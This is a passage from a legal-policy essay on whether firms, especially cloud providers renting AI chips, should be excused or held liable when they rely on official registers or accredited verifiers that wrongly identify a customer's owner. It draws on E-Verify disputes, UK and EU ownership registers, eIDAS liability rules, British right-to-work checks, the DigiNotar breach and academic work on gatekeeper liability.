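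Westat attributed the wrong clearances mainly to identity fraud. A worker presents convincing papers in the name of a real person who is authorized to work in the United States, and E-Verify finds an accurate record that belongs to somebody else. For some documents, the employer can compare the photograph on the card with the one in the government's files, if there is one. The designers had known about this weakness and had seen no immediate solution, so the immunity would be hard to justify by the system's accuracy.

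### When officials blame the employer

In May 2025, the town of Old Orchard Beach, Maine, hired a Jamaican citizen as a reserve police officer for the summer. According to Police Magazine (2025), the police chief said DHS had approved the officer's form through E-Verify on May 12. ICE arrested the officer on July 25 after he tried to buy a gun. ICE (2025) described him as being in the country illegally, and he later agreed to leave.

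DHS Assistant Secretary Tricia McLaughlin then accused the police department of "reckless reliance on E-Verify to justify arming an illegal alien" and said this violated federal law. Town officials told the Press Herald that the man's work permit ran until 2030. The town manager asked what good the government's own computer system was if nobody should trust it.

The immunity clause seems to protect the town's decision to hire the officer, provided that the town acted in good faith. It less clearly protects the decision to arm him, because E-Verify confirmed only that he could work. Jon Bauer, a law professor, told the Press Herald that being allowed to work is not the same as having lawful immigration status, and that people can sometimes get a work permit after a visa expires. To use the immunity against a charge about the gun, the town would have to argue that it also relied on the E-Verify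 result when it armed him. A cloud provider would have the same problem if it used a register of shareholders to decide where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

A similar dispute followed in New Orleans, where ICE arrested a police recruit from Cameroon in January 2026. An immigration judge had signed his final removal order the month before. The Associated Press' *New Orleans police say recruit detained by ICE had been verified* (2026) reports the police department's statement that a DHS system had confirmed he could work and that nobody told the department ICE wanted him until the day of the arrest. DHS did not explain the discrepancy. The confirmation may have been correct when the department received it, because E-Verify does not automatically tell employers when a worker later loses the right to work.

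None of these reports mentions a penalty for the town or the city. But an employer that is immune from penalties can still face public accusations or lose its staff. In 2025, immigration officials raided Glenn Valley Foods, an Omaha food packaging company whose owner said it had used E-Verify and done everything it could to hire eligible workers.

Officials are meanwhile pressing some employers to use E-Verify properly. In November 2026 the government flagged 1,579 federal contractors, which hold more than $53 billion in contracts, for possible gaps in their E-Verify compliance (Betz and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*). It would be unfair to punish contractors both for not using E-Verify and for relying on its results.

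Another reason to protect employers is that those who check more than the rules permit may face a charge of illegal discrimination, as James Cooney, an employment law expert, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer. If the law stops employers from checking further, it is hard to justify holding them liable for what they would have found. This argument is weak for cloud providers, because the November 2026 chip rule calls for them to do "robust due diligence" on who owns and controls their customers.

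A better argument for extending the protection to cloud providers is that the government holds the records and can correct them. The 1996 act requires the agencies behind E-Verify to keep their information as accurate as possible and to correct errors promptly. An employer can do neither. The argument would apply to a cloud provider if a government agency held information identifying a customer's parent company, but perhaps no agency does if the owners have hidden their arrangement.

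### Registers that firms may not rely on alone

European law limits how far firms can rely on registers of company owners. The European Union's 2015 directive on money laundering required member states to set up central registers of beneficial owners, but the same article forbids banks and other regulated firms to rely exclusively on them. Under regulation 28 of the United Kingdom's Money Laundering Regulations, a firm likewise fails to meet its duty to check a company's owners if it relies solely on the official register of "people with significant control".

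British firms must still obtain proof of registration or an extract from the register before they take on a company as a customer, so a firm that skips this step is in breach. The register entry also helps a firm show that it took reasonable measures, provided the firm has other evidence as well.

British and EU firms must also report differences between the register and what they learn about a customer. If a customer's trust deed names one owner and the register names another, a British bank must report any material difference to Companies House, the UK company registry. Since April 2023, this duty has continued for as long as the customer stays with the bank.

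The ban on sole reliance and the duty to report support each other. If banks could copy owners' names from the register, they would never find a discrepancy, and a false entry would remain until somebody happened to notice it. Firms can fairly complain that they help maintain a public register but get no protection for using it. But a bank may have seen contracts and payments that the registry has not, so it is often better able to notice a false entry.

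The new US national register of company owners covers far fewer companies. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they no longer had to name American owners. A Singapore company that only rents chips in Malaysia would not be in the register. The law that created the register allowed banks to consult it with the customer's consent, but gave cloud providers no right to consult it.

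### When the state pays

A firm that loses money because of an official mistake may want compensation as well as an excuse. On February 20, 2009, Companies House recorded a winding-up order against Taylor & Sons Ltd, an engineering firm in Wales, but the court had made the order against Taylor & Son Ltd, an unrelated company. A clerk had entered the order without a company number to identify the right firm, against the registry's own procedures, according to Mondaq's *UK* (2015).

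RNZ (2015) reported that Companies House corrected the entry three days later. By then it had sent the wrong information to subscribers, and it had to correct their copies manually. According to the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings, word spread, and suppliers and the company's bank refused it credit. The company, which had traded for over a hundred years, went out of business.

The company's former co-owner sued, and in January 2015 Mr Justice Edis held in *Sebry v Companies House* (2015) that the registry owed the company a duty of care and that the registry's mistake had caused the company's collapse. The claim was for roughly £9 million, but the court had not yet set damages when the law firm Osborne Clarke described the case in *The £9 million Companies House typo* (2015).

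The duty is very narrow. Olswang's *Registrar of Companies owes duty of care to companies* explains that the registry must take reasonable care to enter a winding-up order against the right company, and that it owes this duty only to a company it wrongly records as wound up. A supplier that lost a good customer because it believed the entry would have had no claim under this duty. The case was also about the registry's own carelessness with a court order, so it gives little help to somebody who relied on a false form that a company had filed.

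The US government has paid after failures in gun background checks. In 2015, several weeks after police arrested Dylann Roof on a drug charge, he tried to buy a handgun. The arrest should have disqualified him, but the FBI later admitted it had made mistakes in its check. Federal law let gun sales go ahead after three days even if the FBI had not finished checking. Roof bought the gun and killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

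Survivors and relatives sued the government for negligence. A district court dismissed the case on two grounds, but a federal appeals court rejected both in August 2019, according to Justia's *Sanders v. United States* (2019). The first ground was a rule that protects officials' discretionary decisions. It did not apply because the FBI's procedures left the examiner no choice, as the South Carolina Law Review (2019) explains. The second was an immunity clause in the law on background checks. The clause protects local governments and individual officials but does not mention the federal government.

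The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the FBI had been negligent. The government then settled for $88 million, $63 million for the families of the dead and $25 million for survivors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department to pay $88 million in settlement with families* (2021). In 2023 it agreed to pay $144.5 million over a 2017 shooting at a Texas church that killed 26 people, according to JURIST's *US Justice Department to give $144.5M to victims* (2023). The Air Force had never sent the gunman's criminal conviction to the FBI's database, so even a careful search would have missed it.

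These payments went to people the gunmen had harmed. A cloud provider fined after relying on incorrect data from a government database would have a much weaker claim. The families sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence. The act excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation, which is roughly what a provider would allege, and claims that arise in a foreign country.

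Under the Land Registration Act 2002, which applies in England and Wales, the land registry compensates people who lose money because of a mistake in the register, even if they can't show that an official was careless. It pays nothing to a claimant who committed fraud or whose loss was entirely due to their own carelessness, and it pays less to one who was partly to blame. If someone else's fraud caused the mistake, the registry can try to recover the money from that person.

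The state can offer this guarantee because the registry examines each transfer before recording it, and the value of the land usually limits the loss. Registration also makes the buyer the legal owner, so the register is unlikely to differ from the legal position. A company ownership register lacks these advantages. Filing a form that names someone as a company's owner does not make them the owner, and the loss is hard to value when computing power reaches the wrong customer.

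### Registries that verify and registries that file

How much protection a firm should get depends heavily on where the registry's information came from. Some records contain the government's own decisions, such as granting a work permit or adding a name to the Entity List. Nobody can lie to the government about whether it has made such a decision, but clerks can lose the record or attach it to the wrong person. Other records, including many entries in company registers, contain only what somebody reported.

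| Official source | What the government decides or checks | How it can still mislead | What a firm gains by using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Verify | Whether a named person may work | A worker uses somebody else's identity, or later loses the right to work | Immunity if it relies in good faith |
| Land register in England and Wales | Who owns the land, from the transfer documents | A forger deceives the registry | Compensation for most losses from mistakes |
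| Beneficial ownership registers in the EU and UK | Usually much less than who really controls the company | The company files a false or incomplete name | Some evidence of care, if the firm has other evidence too |

Even a registry that verifies its information can miss impersonation, as E-Verify shows. The government knows whether it gave someone a work permit, but not necessarily whether that person is the one applying for the job. A reliance rule could protect an employer from errors in the permit records while still requiring it to notice when an applicant looks nothing like the photograph.

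A registry can also verify only some of the information it records. In November 2025, Britain began requiring company directors and people with significant control to verify their identities. This makes it harder to register an invented person as an owner, but a verified name may still belong to a nominee.

### The Singapore customer in the company register

Suppose the local owner in the Singapore case is a nominee and the customer hid the agreement from everyone. The company register correctly names him as the legal shareholder. A rule as generous as the E-Verify immunity would protect the provider for believing that he held the shares, but not necessarily for concluding that the company had no Chinese parent. Under the European rules, the provider would need the verifier's report as well as the register entry.

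That report would not be separate evidence if the verifier had copied the name from the register, so the provider should ask where the name came from, especially for a rental of a thousand chips. If the nominee agreement was in the verifier's file and somebody had read it, a British bank in the provider's place would have had to investigate and probably report the discrepancy. It would be hard to blame the registry for a document it never received.

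The register could even count against the provider if the owner sold the company to the Chinese parent six weeks after the check and the parties promptly recorded the sale. Anyone who searched the register could then see the new owner, but a provider that never looked again would still have the old extract on file. In a sanctions case, OFAC could treat the new entry as readily available information. If the parties kept the sale secret, the entry would be out of date through no fault of the registry, and the provider would have a better excuse.

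The registry would clearly be at fault if a clerk had instead confused two companies with similar names, as in the Taylor & Sons case, and recorded the local man as the owner of the wrong one. As before, the provider would probably escape liability under the November 2026 chip rule, but not under US sanctions law if the parent were on the SDN List. The provider would also have no claim in Britain under the duty in the Taylor & Sons case, or in the United States for a foreign registry's mistake. Asking the customer to confirm the entry might not have helped, because a customer that wanted to hide its Chinese parent would have had no reason to correct it.

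## Who answers when an accredited verifier is wrong

Anyone can start a firm that sells reports on who owns other companies. If a cloud provider buys a report that turns out to be wrong, the provider can sue the seller under their contract. But the US bank rules do not excuse a bank for the mistakes of a contractor that has no legal duty to identify the customer. Accreditation can create such a duty. An accredited verifier must usually meet official standards before it starts work, accept audits or inspections, and answer to a supervisor that can revoke its accreditation.

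Some schemes test verifiers much more strictly than others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, covers "trust services", such as issuing electronic certificates that show who signed a document or who runs a website. A firm that wants the higher, "qualified" status must satisfy an approved auditor and then a national supervisor. It must pay for a new audit at least every two years, and the supervisor can order another at any time. If the firm does not fix a serious failing, the supervisor can withdraw the firm's qualified status.

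Britain has a lighter scheme for the agents who verify company directors' identities. According to Companies House's *Being an Authorised Corporate Service Provider (ACSP)*, an agent can register if an official body already supervises its compliance with money laundering rules, as with many accountants, solicitors and company formation agents. Companies House publishes a list of agents, but says in *List of Authorised Corporate Service Providers (ACSPs)* (2025) that it "does not endorse or recommend" them and advises customers to research their reputation. A cloud provider could therefore take only limited assurance from finding its verifier on a similar list.

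### Compensation under European law

Article 11 of eIDAS covers liability for national electronic identities that people can use in other EU countries. Suppose an impostor uses a Portuguese electronic identity to log in to a German website and causes somebody a loss. Portugal is liable if it failed to ensure that the identity data belonged to the right person, or that the website could check the identity online. The issuer is liable if it gave the electronic identity to the wrong person. Whoever runs the online check is liable if the check did not work correctly. Each is liable only for cross-border transactions, and only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

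Each party therefore pays for mistakes in the step it controls. If a forger deceives them all despite their care, none of them pays. The article also leaves the website operator's liability to national law, so an operator that breaks a rule binding on it cannot use the article as an excuse.

Article 13, which covers trust services, is closer to what a cloud provider would need. A firm that provides these services is liable for damage it causes, intentionally or negligently, by failing to meet its obligations under the regulation. Anyone harmed can claim, including people with no contract with the firm. This would help a cloud provider whose customer had bought a certificate and shown it to several providers.

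The claimant has to prove that the firm was negligent unless the firm is qualified, in which case the law presumes negligence or intent and the firm has to prove otherwise. This presumption makes sense because the firm has the file and the claimant usually doesn't. The claimant must still show that the firm broke one of its obligations and that this caused the loss.

A firm is also not liable for damage from uses of its service beyond a limit it set, if it told its customers about the limit in advance and other people can recognize it. For example, if a certificate states that it confirms only a company's legal name, a cloud provider that treated it as proof of who owned the company would probably have no claim.

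The European Union's 2024 amendment to the regulation kept the presumption against qualified firms and added an explicit right to seek compensation, including for non-financial harm. Member states must now also allow fines for companies of at least €5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The amendment made the rule on notices harder to interpret. In the version the European Union adopted in 2014, firms were liable "without prejudice to" the paragraph on limits, so a valid limit reduced their liability. They are now liable "notwithstanding" that paragraph. Taken literally, this means the limits no longer protect them. But the paragraph on limits is still there and would have no effect if the new wording were taken literally, so a court may well decide that the new wording changes nothing.

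### An excuse that depends on two firms

Article 13 can get a firm its money back, but it does not excuse the firm from a penalty. British law on illegal working does excuse an employer that carries out the prescribed check before the job starts. Without this "statutory excuse", an employer can owe a civil penalty for hiring someone who isn't allowed to do the job, even if it didn't know. The maximum is £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for repeat breaches, according to the law firm DavidsonMorris' *Right to Work Checks*.

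For workers with British or Irish passports, the employer may use a private digital verification service for part of this check. The service must be on the government register run by the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) and follow OfDIA's *Supplementary code for digital right to work checks (1.0)* (2026). This is about the closest thing in existing law to what a cloud provider would want under sanctions law, since it combines a penalty that does not require knowledge with an excuse for using an accredited private verifier.

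The Home Office's *Draft* (2026) of a new employer's guide, written to take effect on October 1, 2026, leaves the employer with several duties. The employer must choose a registered service, obtain the result, and satisfy itself that the photograph and personal details belong to the person it is hiring. It can carry out this last step in person, on a video call, or with the service's facial recognition software. It must keep a copy of the result for as long as the person works there and for two years afterwards.

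The employer does not have to be an expert on forgeries, because under the guide a document is obviously false only if an untrained person would notice the problem in a "careful but brief inspection" without special equipment. But an employer that hires someone who plainly isn't the person in the photograph has no excuse, whatever the verification service reported.

The Home Office grants the excuse only if both the employer and the verification service carried out the check as prescribed. Suppose an applicant has an excellent forged passport. If the service follows every rule, and the employer compares the photograph and keeps the record, the employer is excused. If the service skips a required step, the employer appears to lose the excuse and have to pay the penalty, even though it had no way to see what the service's staff were doing. The guide makes the employer, not the service, responsible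 for the check.

The scheme therefore protects an employer when a forger deceives a careful verifier, but not when the verifier is careless. That is hard on the employer, which has little besides the official register to help it choose a service. The government could answer that employers would otherwise buy the cheapest check without asking how it worked.

An employer can also lose the statutory excuse by using a registered service to check someone it doesn't cover. Personnel Today reported warnings from lawyers, including Emma Brooksbanks of Freeths, that a digital check of a foreign national gives no excuse because the services' identity checks are for British and Irish passport holders.

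A 2025 act extends the penalty to companies further up a chain of contracts, but only for engagements that begin on or after October 1, 2026. If a builder gets workers for a job from a labor supplier, the government may treat the builder as their employer too. DLA Piper's *UK draft right to work guidance clarifies the expanded regime* (2026) warns that contractual and operational safeguards must be in place before the work starts and that contract wording alone will not be enough. A cloud provider is in a similar position to the builder when its reseller has promised to check the final customers.

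### Agents who verify company directors

Agents have been able to verify identities for Companies House since April 2025, and they face more personal risk than a digital verification service's customers might expect. *The Registrar (Identity Verification and Authorised Corporate Service Providers) Regulations 2025* (UK Government, 2025) require an agent to be satisfied that a person's details are true, send the registry a statement describing the evidence, and keep the records for seven years. An agent who fails to keep them without a reasonable excuse commits a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

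Making a false statement to the registry is also an offense, even if the person believed it, unless they have a "reasonable excuse". The Law Society's *Confirming identity verification to Companies House as a solicitor* explains that conviction in England and Wales carries a fine. Companies House can also impose a financial penalty itself, but only if satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the person broke the law. The government's notes on the legislation indicate that an honest mistake by a professional, or reasonable reliance on information from others, should count as a reasonable excuse.

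Solicitors need that excuse because they often have to rely on an agent's work. A solicitor who notifies the registry of a company's new director must include the personal code that the registry gave the director after the identity check. The Law Society says a solicitor cannot independently check that the code belongs to that person. It suggests steps such as looking for a note on the public register or asking for the email that contained the code, but warns that these do not guarantee protection. The solicitor can rely on the agent's check, but only a court can decide whether it was reasonable to do so.

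Companies House can suspend an agent while it investigates, and can remove one if it has reasonable cause to believe that the agent is not "fit and proper". It publishes the names in *Ceased or suspended Authorised Corporate Service Providers (ACSPs)* (2025), a page that was updated more than 20 times in its first ten months. Unlike eIDAS, the 2025 regulations do not give people who relied on a bad check a right to compensation.

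| Scheme | How a verifier qualifies | What a careless verifier risks | What the firm that relied on it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified trust services in the EU | An audit and a supervisor's approval | Compensation claims, fines and loss of status | A claim for money |
| Digital right-to-work checks in Britain | Certification and a place on the register | Losing its place on the register | An excuse, but only if the verifier did the check properly |
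| Companies House agents | Supervision for money laundering | A fine, prosecution, suspension or removal | A "reasonable excuse" if it repeats a false statement |

### Verifiers whose customers want a yes

Agents for Companies House depend on fees from the people they check, and a company that is refused a certificate will not usually go back to the same verifier. Even a qualified trust service pays for its own audits.

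Martin Swain, director of intelligence at Companies House, said that most agents provide legitimate services but that some are "careless, even reckless", according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House shuts down brass plate factory for China based clients*. He went further in City AM's *Companies House crackdown*, calling some agents "complicit in criminality". Neither remark includes a figure for how common such agents are, and an agent that helps criminals might do so regardless of who paid it.

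Pollution inspections provide better evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment there. For a random group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid. Emissions are also easier to recheck than a private agreement between shareholders.

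Making verifiers more liable should give them a reason to turn customers down, but it could also drive careful firms out of the market. Elemental's *Companies House Begins Suspending ACSPs & Why Law Firms Are Sitting Out* reports that law firms have stayed away from identity verification, partly because of the liability for wrongful filings. Elemental sells services to companies in this field, so it benefits if law firms send the work elsewhere. But its explanation is plausible, because a law firm would earn little from checking a passport and has a valuable reputation to lose, while a new shell company has much less to fear from a large claim.

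### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that web browsers used to confirm that a site was genuine. It had passed audits, and the Dutch telecommunications regulator had registered it to issue qualified certificates. In the summer of 2011 a hacker broke into its systems and created at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the certificate, nearly all of them in Iran.

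The browsers generally accepted the certificate because it carried a genuine DigiNotar signature. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. The attack came to light only in late August, after an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser saw a warning. Fox-IT found outdated software on DigiNotar's public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, problems that the audits had evidently not prevented.

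Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also hurt customers whose certificates were genuine. The Dutch government, one of these customers, took over running the company while it replaced its own certificates. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands so that official websites would keep working. DigiNotar went bankrupt on September 20, about three weeks after the attack became public.

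DigiNotar's parent company had bought it that January for about €10 million. Even if DigiNotar could have paid that whole sum to 300,000 victims, each would have received about €33. Today's Article 13 would not have helped them much. The Google certificate was not qualified, so a victim would have had to prove negligence. Fox-IT's report would have made that easier, but DigiNotar was bankrupt.

eIDAS does address some of what went wrong. Trust services must report a serious security breach within 24 hours of discovering it, and qualified ones must have a plan for closing down without leaving their users stranded. They must also have enough money, liability insurance, or both to cover claims under Article 13, although the regulation does not set an amount.

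An ownership verifier could fail in a similar way if it were hacked, or if its staff misunderstood a type of document and made the same mistake in hundreds of files. Every provider that used those files would then have the wrong answer. A single error can also spread at Companies House, where an impostor verified by an agent can use the same personal code for one company after another. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that the registry had issued 3.81 million of these codes by March 2026.

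Such errors also take time to correct. Companies House may ask people to verify their identities again if it suspects that their evidence was misleading, but they normally have 42 days to do so and remain verified in the meantime. A cloud customer with a thousand chips could do a great deal of computing in that time.

### What contracts and insurance can do

A cloud provider can try to protect itself with an indemnity, a promise by the verifier to cover the provider's losses if the report is wrong. Verifiers usually insist on capping this amount, often at a multiple of their fee. In the earlier sanctions example, an honest provider that did not report itself faced a base penalty of $377,700. If the verifier charged $3,000 and capped its liability at ten times that, the provider would recover $30,000, or about 8 percent of the penalty.

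A cap this low leaves the verifier with little to lose, but a verifier could not sensibly accept unlimited liability for a $3,000 report. It would have to charge much more, and the provider might then do the research itself.

Compulsory insurance helps when a verifier is too small to pay claims itself. It also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the verifier and charge more if its work is poor. But policies normally cap the total paid out each year. Suppose a verifier has $5 million of cover and makes the same mistake about 40 customers, costing each customer's provider $500,000. The claims total $20 million, so the insurance pays only a quarter of that amount. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate fraud by the insured firm, so a provider might get nothing if the verifier helped the customer hide its owner.

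Even a generous indemnity from the verifier does not change whom the government can punish. OFAC's rules forbid the provider itself to supply a sanctioned customer, and OFAC has no contract with the verifier. If a provider could transfer this liability by contract, it could pay an empty shell company to accept it, and nobody with money to lose would have a reason to check customers properly. A contract also cannot transfer criminal liability from the provider's director to the verifier's.

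A provider may not be able to recover a fine as ordinary damages. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal rejected the supermarket Safeway's attempt to recover a competition penalty from former directors and employees, because the law had made the company itself responsible. That penalty required the company to have been at fault, so a provider fined without fault would have a better argument, but it could not count on winning. Other losses, such as the cost of investigating what happened, should be easier to recover.

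Besides any compensation terms, the verifier can agree in the contract to hand over its evidence on request, report mistakes at once, and state exactly what it did not check. These promises are among the most useful in the contract because they help the provider stop supplying the wrong customer sooner and show regulators what it knew.

### The Singapore customer's certificate

In the Singapore case, the provider's verifier was officially accredited, but accreditation alone does little to establish who should pay. Suppose Singapore had a law like Article 13 and the verifier had the equivalent of qualified status for checking ownership.

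If the customer hid the nominee agreement from everyone, the verifier would have to show that it was not negligent. It could probably do so by producing the share register it examined and the questions it asked. The provider would then get no compensation. But under a rule like the right-to-work excuse, the provider would also owe no penalty as long as it did its own part of the check, so the public would bear the loss.

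If the agreement was in the verifier's file and nobody read it, the verifier would find it very hard to prove that it had been careful. The provider would have a good claim against it, unless the report had warned that it covered only legal shareholders. But under a rule like the right-to-work scheme, the provider would lose its excuse because the verifier had not done its job properly. The provider would have to pay the penalty and then try to recover it from the verifier, which might be unable to pay and might argue that nobody can pass on a fine.

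If the owner sold the company six weeks after the certificate was issued, the certificate would have been correct when issued, and the verifier would owe nothing unless it had also agreed to watch for changes. Under eIDAS, a qualified firm that decides to revoke a certificate must publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request, and anyone relying on the certificate must be able to check its status free of charge. But somebody has to tell the verifier about the sale first, and a customer concealing its new parent has no reason to.

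The right-to-work scheme handles changes better in one respect. An employer's excuse lasts for the whole employment if the worker is a British citizen, but if the worker has only temporary permission, the excuse expires and the employer must check again. A company's ownership is more like temporary permission, since the owner can sell the company at any time. With a certificate that expired after a month, the provider would have had to ask again before the sale, and again about two weeks after it.

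An agent like those at Companies House would have helped least, because it would have confirmed that the local owner was who he said he was, which was true in all three versions.

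## Arguments for excusing the provider and for holding it liable

US and British bank rules differ on whether a firm is liable for another firm's careless customer check, and sanctions law can penalize a firm that wasn't careless. Lawmakers writing a rule for cloud providers have to choose among these approaches, and the choice depends mostly on how firms would behave under each.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi defined the goal of accident law as reducing, as far as is fair, the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. By this standard, spending $10 million to prevent $1 million of harm is a waste. Liability should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply. That is the registry if its clerk confuses two companies, or the verifier if it doesn't read a nominee agreement.

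The customer could have avoided the harm most easily, by telling the truth, but its assets may be out of reach, so governments turn to the provider. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A cloud provider fits this description because it can refuse to rent out its chips.

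### Could the provider have found out?

One argument for excusing the provider is that a penalty is pointless if the firm could not have avoided the breach at a reasonable cost. A provider that has searched a company register and hired a specialist cannot cheaply discover what neither the search nor the specialist found, so penalizing it would cost it money without preventing breaches like this one.

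The cloud industry has some evidence that verifying customers is difficult and expensive. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that providers would have to check documents from around the world, in many languages and without meeting anyone, and says most are not equipped to do this. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association, cites a survey in which each customer review cost global banks $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Commerce estimated 20 minutes and $39 for its 2024 proposal. The association has an interest in high figures, and a bank review covers more than ownership, but $39 is unlikely to cover tracing a company through three countries' registers.

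The claim that the provider could not have found out is the easiest part of this argument to attack. A provider does not need to repeat the whole check for every customer, and it can easily ask why a Chinese company is paying a Singapore customer's bills. The provider can also reduce the risk without learning the truth. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a test for strict liability that asks who was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A provider that cannot identify the real customer behind a nominee can still start a new customer on 50 chips, charge it more or turn it away.

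But those precautions hurt honest start-ups, and a patient customer with a convincing nominee would get past most of them. If the provider had nothing odd to notice, the argument from cost is a good one.

### When the state recommended the source

Another argument for excusing the provider is that it would be unfair for the state to tell firms to consult a source and then punish a firm that did so and honestly acted on the answer. Officials in the Maine town that relied on E-Verify when it hired a police officer made much the same complaint.

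A state's recommendation of a source excuses the provider only if it covered the fact that turned out to be wrong. A government that tells drivers to check their mirrors is not promising that the blind spot is empty. In cloud computing, the state has recommended almost nothing, since the summary of the November 2026 rule does not name any register or verifier as sufficient.

If a government named a source, though, punishing the provider for that source's mistakes would be both unfair and useless. A fine on the provider would give a careless registry clerk no reason to take more care, and if the same government ran the registry, it would be collecting money for its own error.

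A private verifier is different because it can be held responsible. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that enforcers should stop giving companies credit for relying on outside experts unless those experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least transparency. Otherwise a company can hire an adviser who risks nothing and use the advice as an excuse. The US bank rule partly addresses this concern by allowing banks to rely only on supervised institutions.

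### Repeated checks and dropped customers

Supporters of protection also warn that without it, providers will repeat checks that somebody else has already done well, or refuse customers from whole countries, even when the benefits of serving them would outweigh the risk to society. They expect this because a strictly liable provider bears the whole penalty for misidentifying a customer but gains only its profit from serving one, while most of the benefit may go to the customer.

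*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani 2002) made this argument about internet companies. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using its network to share music through Napster. Yale immediately blocked Napster. The block did Yale little harm because the loss fell on its students, including any who used Napster lawfully.

Banks have dropped customers in a similar way. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money transfer firms, citing the risk of money laundering. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. It had to get a temporary injunction from the High Court in London to keep its account. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, a major channel for money going from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the transfer firms that used it. The bank's federal regulator had ordered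 it to tighten its controls the year before.

But protection for reliance probably would not have saved those accounts. US banks had been able to rely on other institutions' identity checks since 2003. That probably didn't help Merchants Bank, because another firm's identity check doesn't replace monitoring a customer's transactions. Banks also earn little from money transfer firms, whereas a cloud provider has good reason to make a lot of effort for a customer who wants a thousand chips. Cloud providers usually charge by use, so they lose revenue whenever they turn somebody away. Hamdani expected businesses with this kind of pricing, such as auction sites that take a share of each sale, to be less overcautious than a university that gives its students free internet access.

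The danger is therefore greatest for small customers in places with a bad reputation, and unclear rules increase it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that without guidance they can rely on, providers with enough resources will feel strong pressure to read the rules conservatively and collect too much customer information. Such guidance may be getting harder to obtain. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement of export controls and engaging less with industry.

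### What the provider earns and what it sees

One argument for holding the provider liable is that a firm should pay for harm when it profits from the risk and is well placed to notice trouble. The provider profits from the rental and, unlike a registry, can see how the customer behaves.

The argument depends on what the provider can see, because profit alone doesn't distinguish it from the verifier, which also earns a fee from the customer. The industry says providers see little. According to ITIF, banks see the content of financial transactions, while cloud firms generally have no access to their customers' content. Providers offer controls that keep a customer's AI model and training data private even from the provider.

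Without looking at any of that, a provider still knows who pays the bills, where the connections come from, how many chips the customer uses, and whether the customer suddenly asked for ten times as many. A careful Chinese parent company could hide these signs by paying through the Singapore company and routing its engineers' connections through an office there. What the provider can see is a good reason to hold it liable for ignoring warning signs, but not for holding it liable when there were none.

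Liability also achieves little if a customer refused by one provider can go to another. Kraakman (1998) notes in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoers depends largely on how easily they can get around the honest gatekeepers. ITIF points out that criminals can buy access to already verified accounts. That is easier for someone who needs one server than for someone who needs a thousand connected chips. The November 2026 rule also applies to non-American firms that transfer the chips, so the customer would have to find a careless provider rather than just a foreign one.

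### Does protection make firms careless?

A protected provider gains nothing from checks beyond those its protection requires. Officials can write down only some of what a careful provider would do, so the provider will skip the rest. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that when a person is liable only for falling below a standard of care, taking more care than the standard requires costs money without saving any.

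This affects research as well as checks on individual customers. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, observes that people tend to neglect anything the legal standard leaves out, such as research into safety technology. A protected cloud provider would have little reason to develop software that spots disguised customers. The problem is worse if the provider is liable only for what it actually knew, because, as Hamdani warns, such a rule encourages firms to ignore misconduct.

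But strict liability can also discourage firms from monitoring for misconduct. Kraakman describes a finding by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that monitoring helps a strictly liable firm prevent misconduct but also makes the authorities more likely to discover the misconduct it fails to prevent. For example, a cloud provider that investigates a customer and draws the wrong conclusion creates a record that investigators can use against it.

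Protection from liability can be conditional. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to give gatekeepers in the securities markets immunity from later claims if they fulfill a duty to report and continue to act in good faith. The proposal sets the threshold for action so that gatekeepers cannot easily avoid it with a "head-in-the-sand" approach.

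### Harm to people outside the deal

One argument for holding even a careful provider liable is that people harmed by a weapons program or a cyberattack had no part in the rental and could not protect themselves from it. Their losses are the same whether or not the provider was careful. On this view, if an innocent party must bear the loss, it should be the firm that chose to run the risk for profit.

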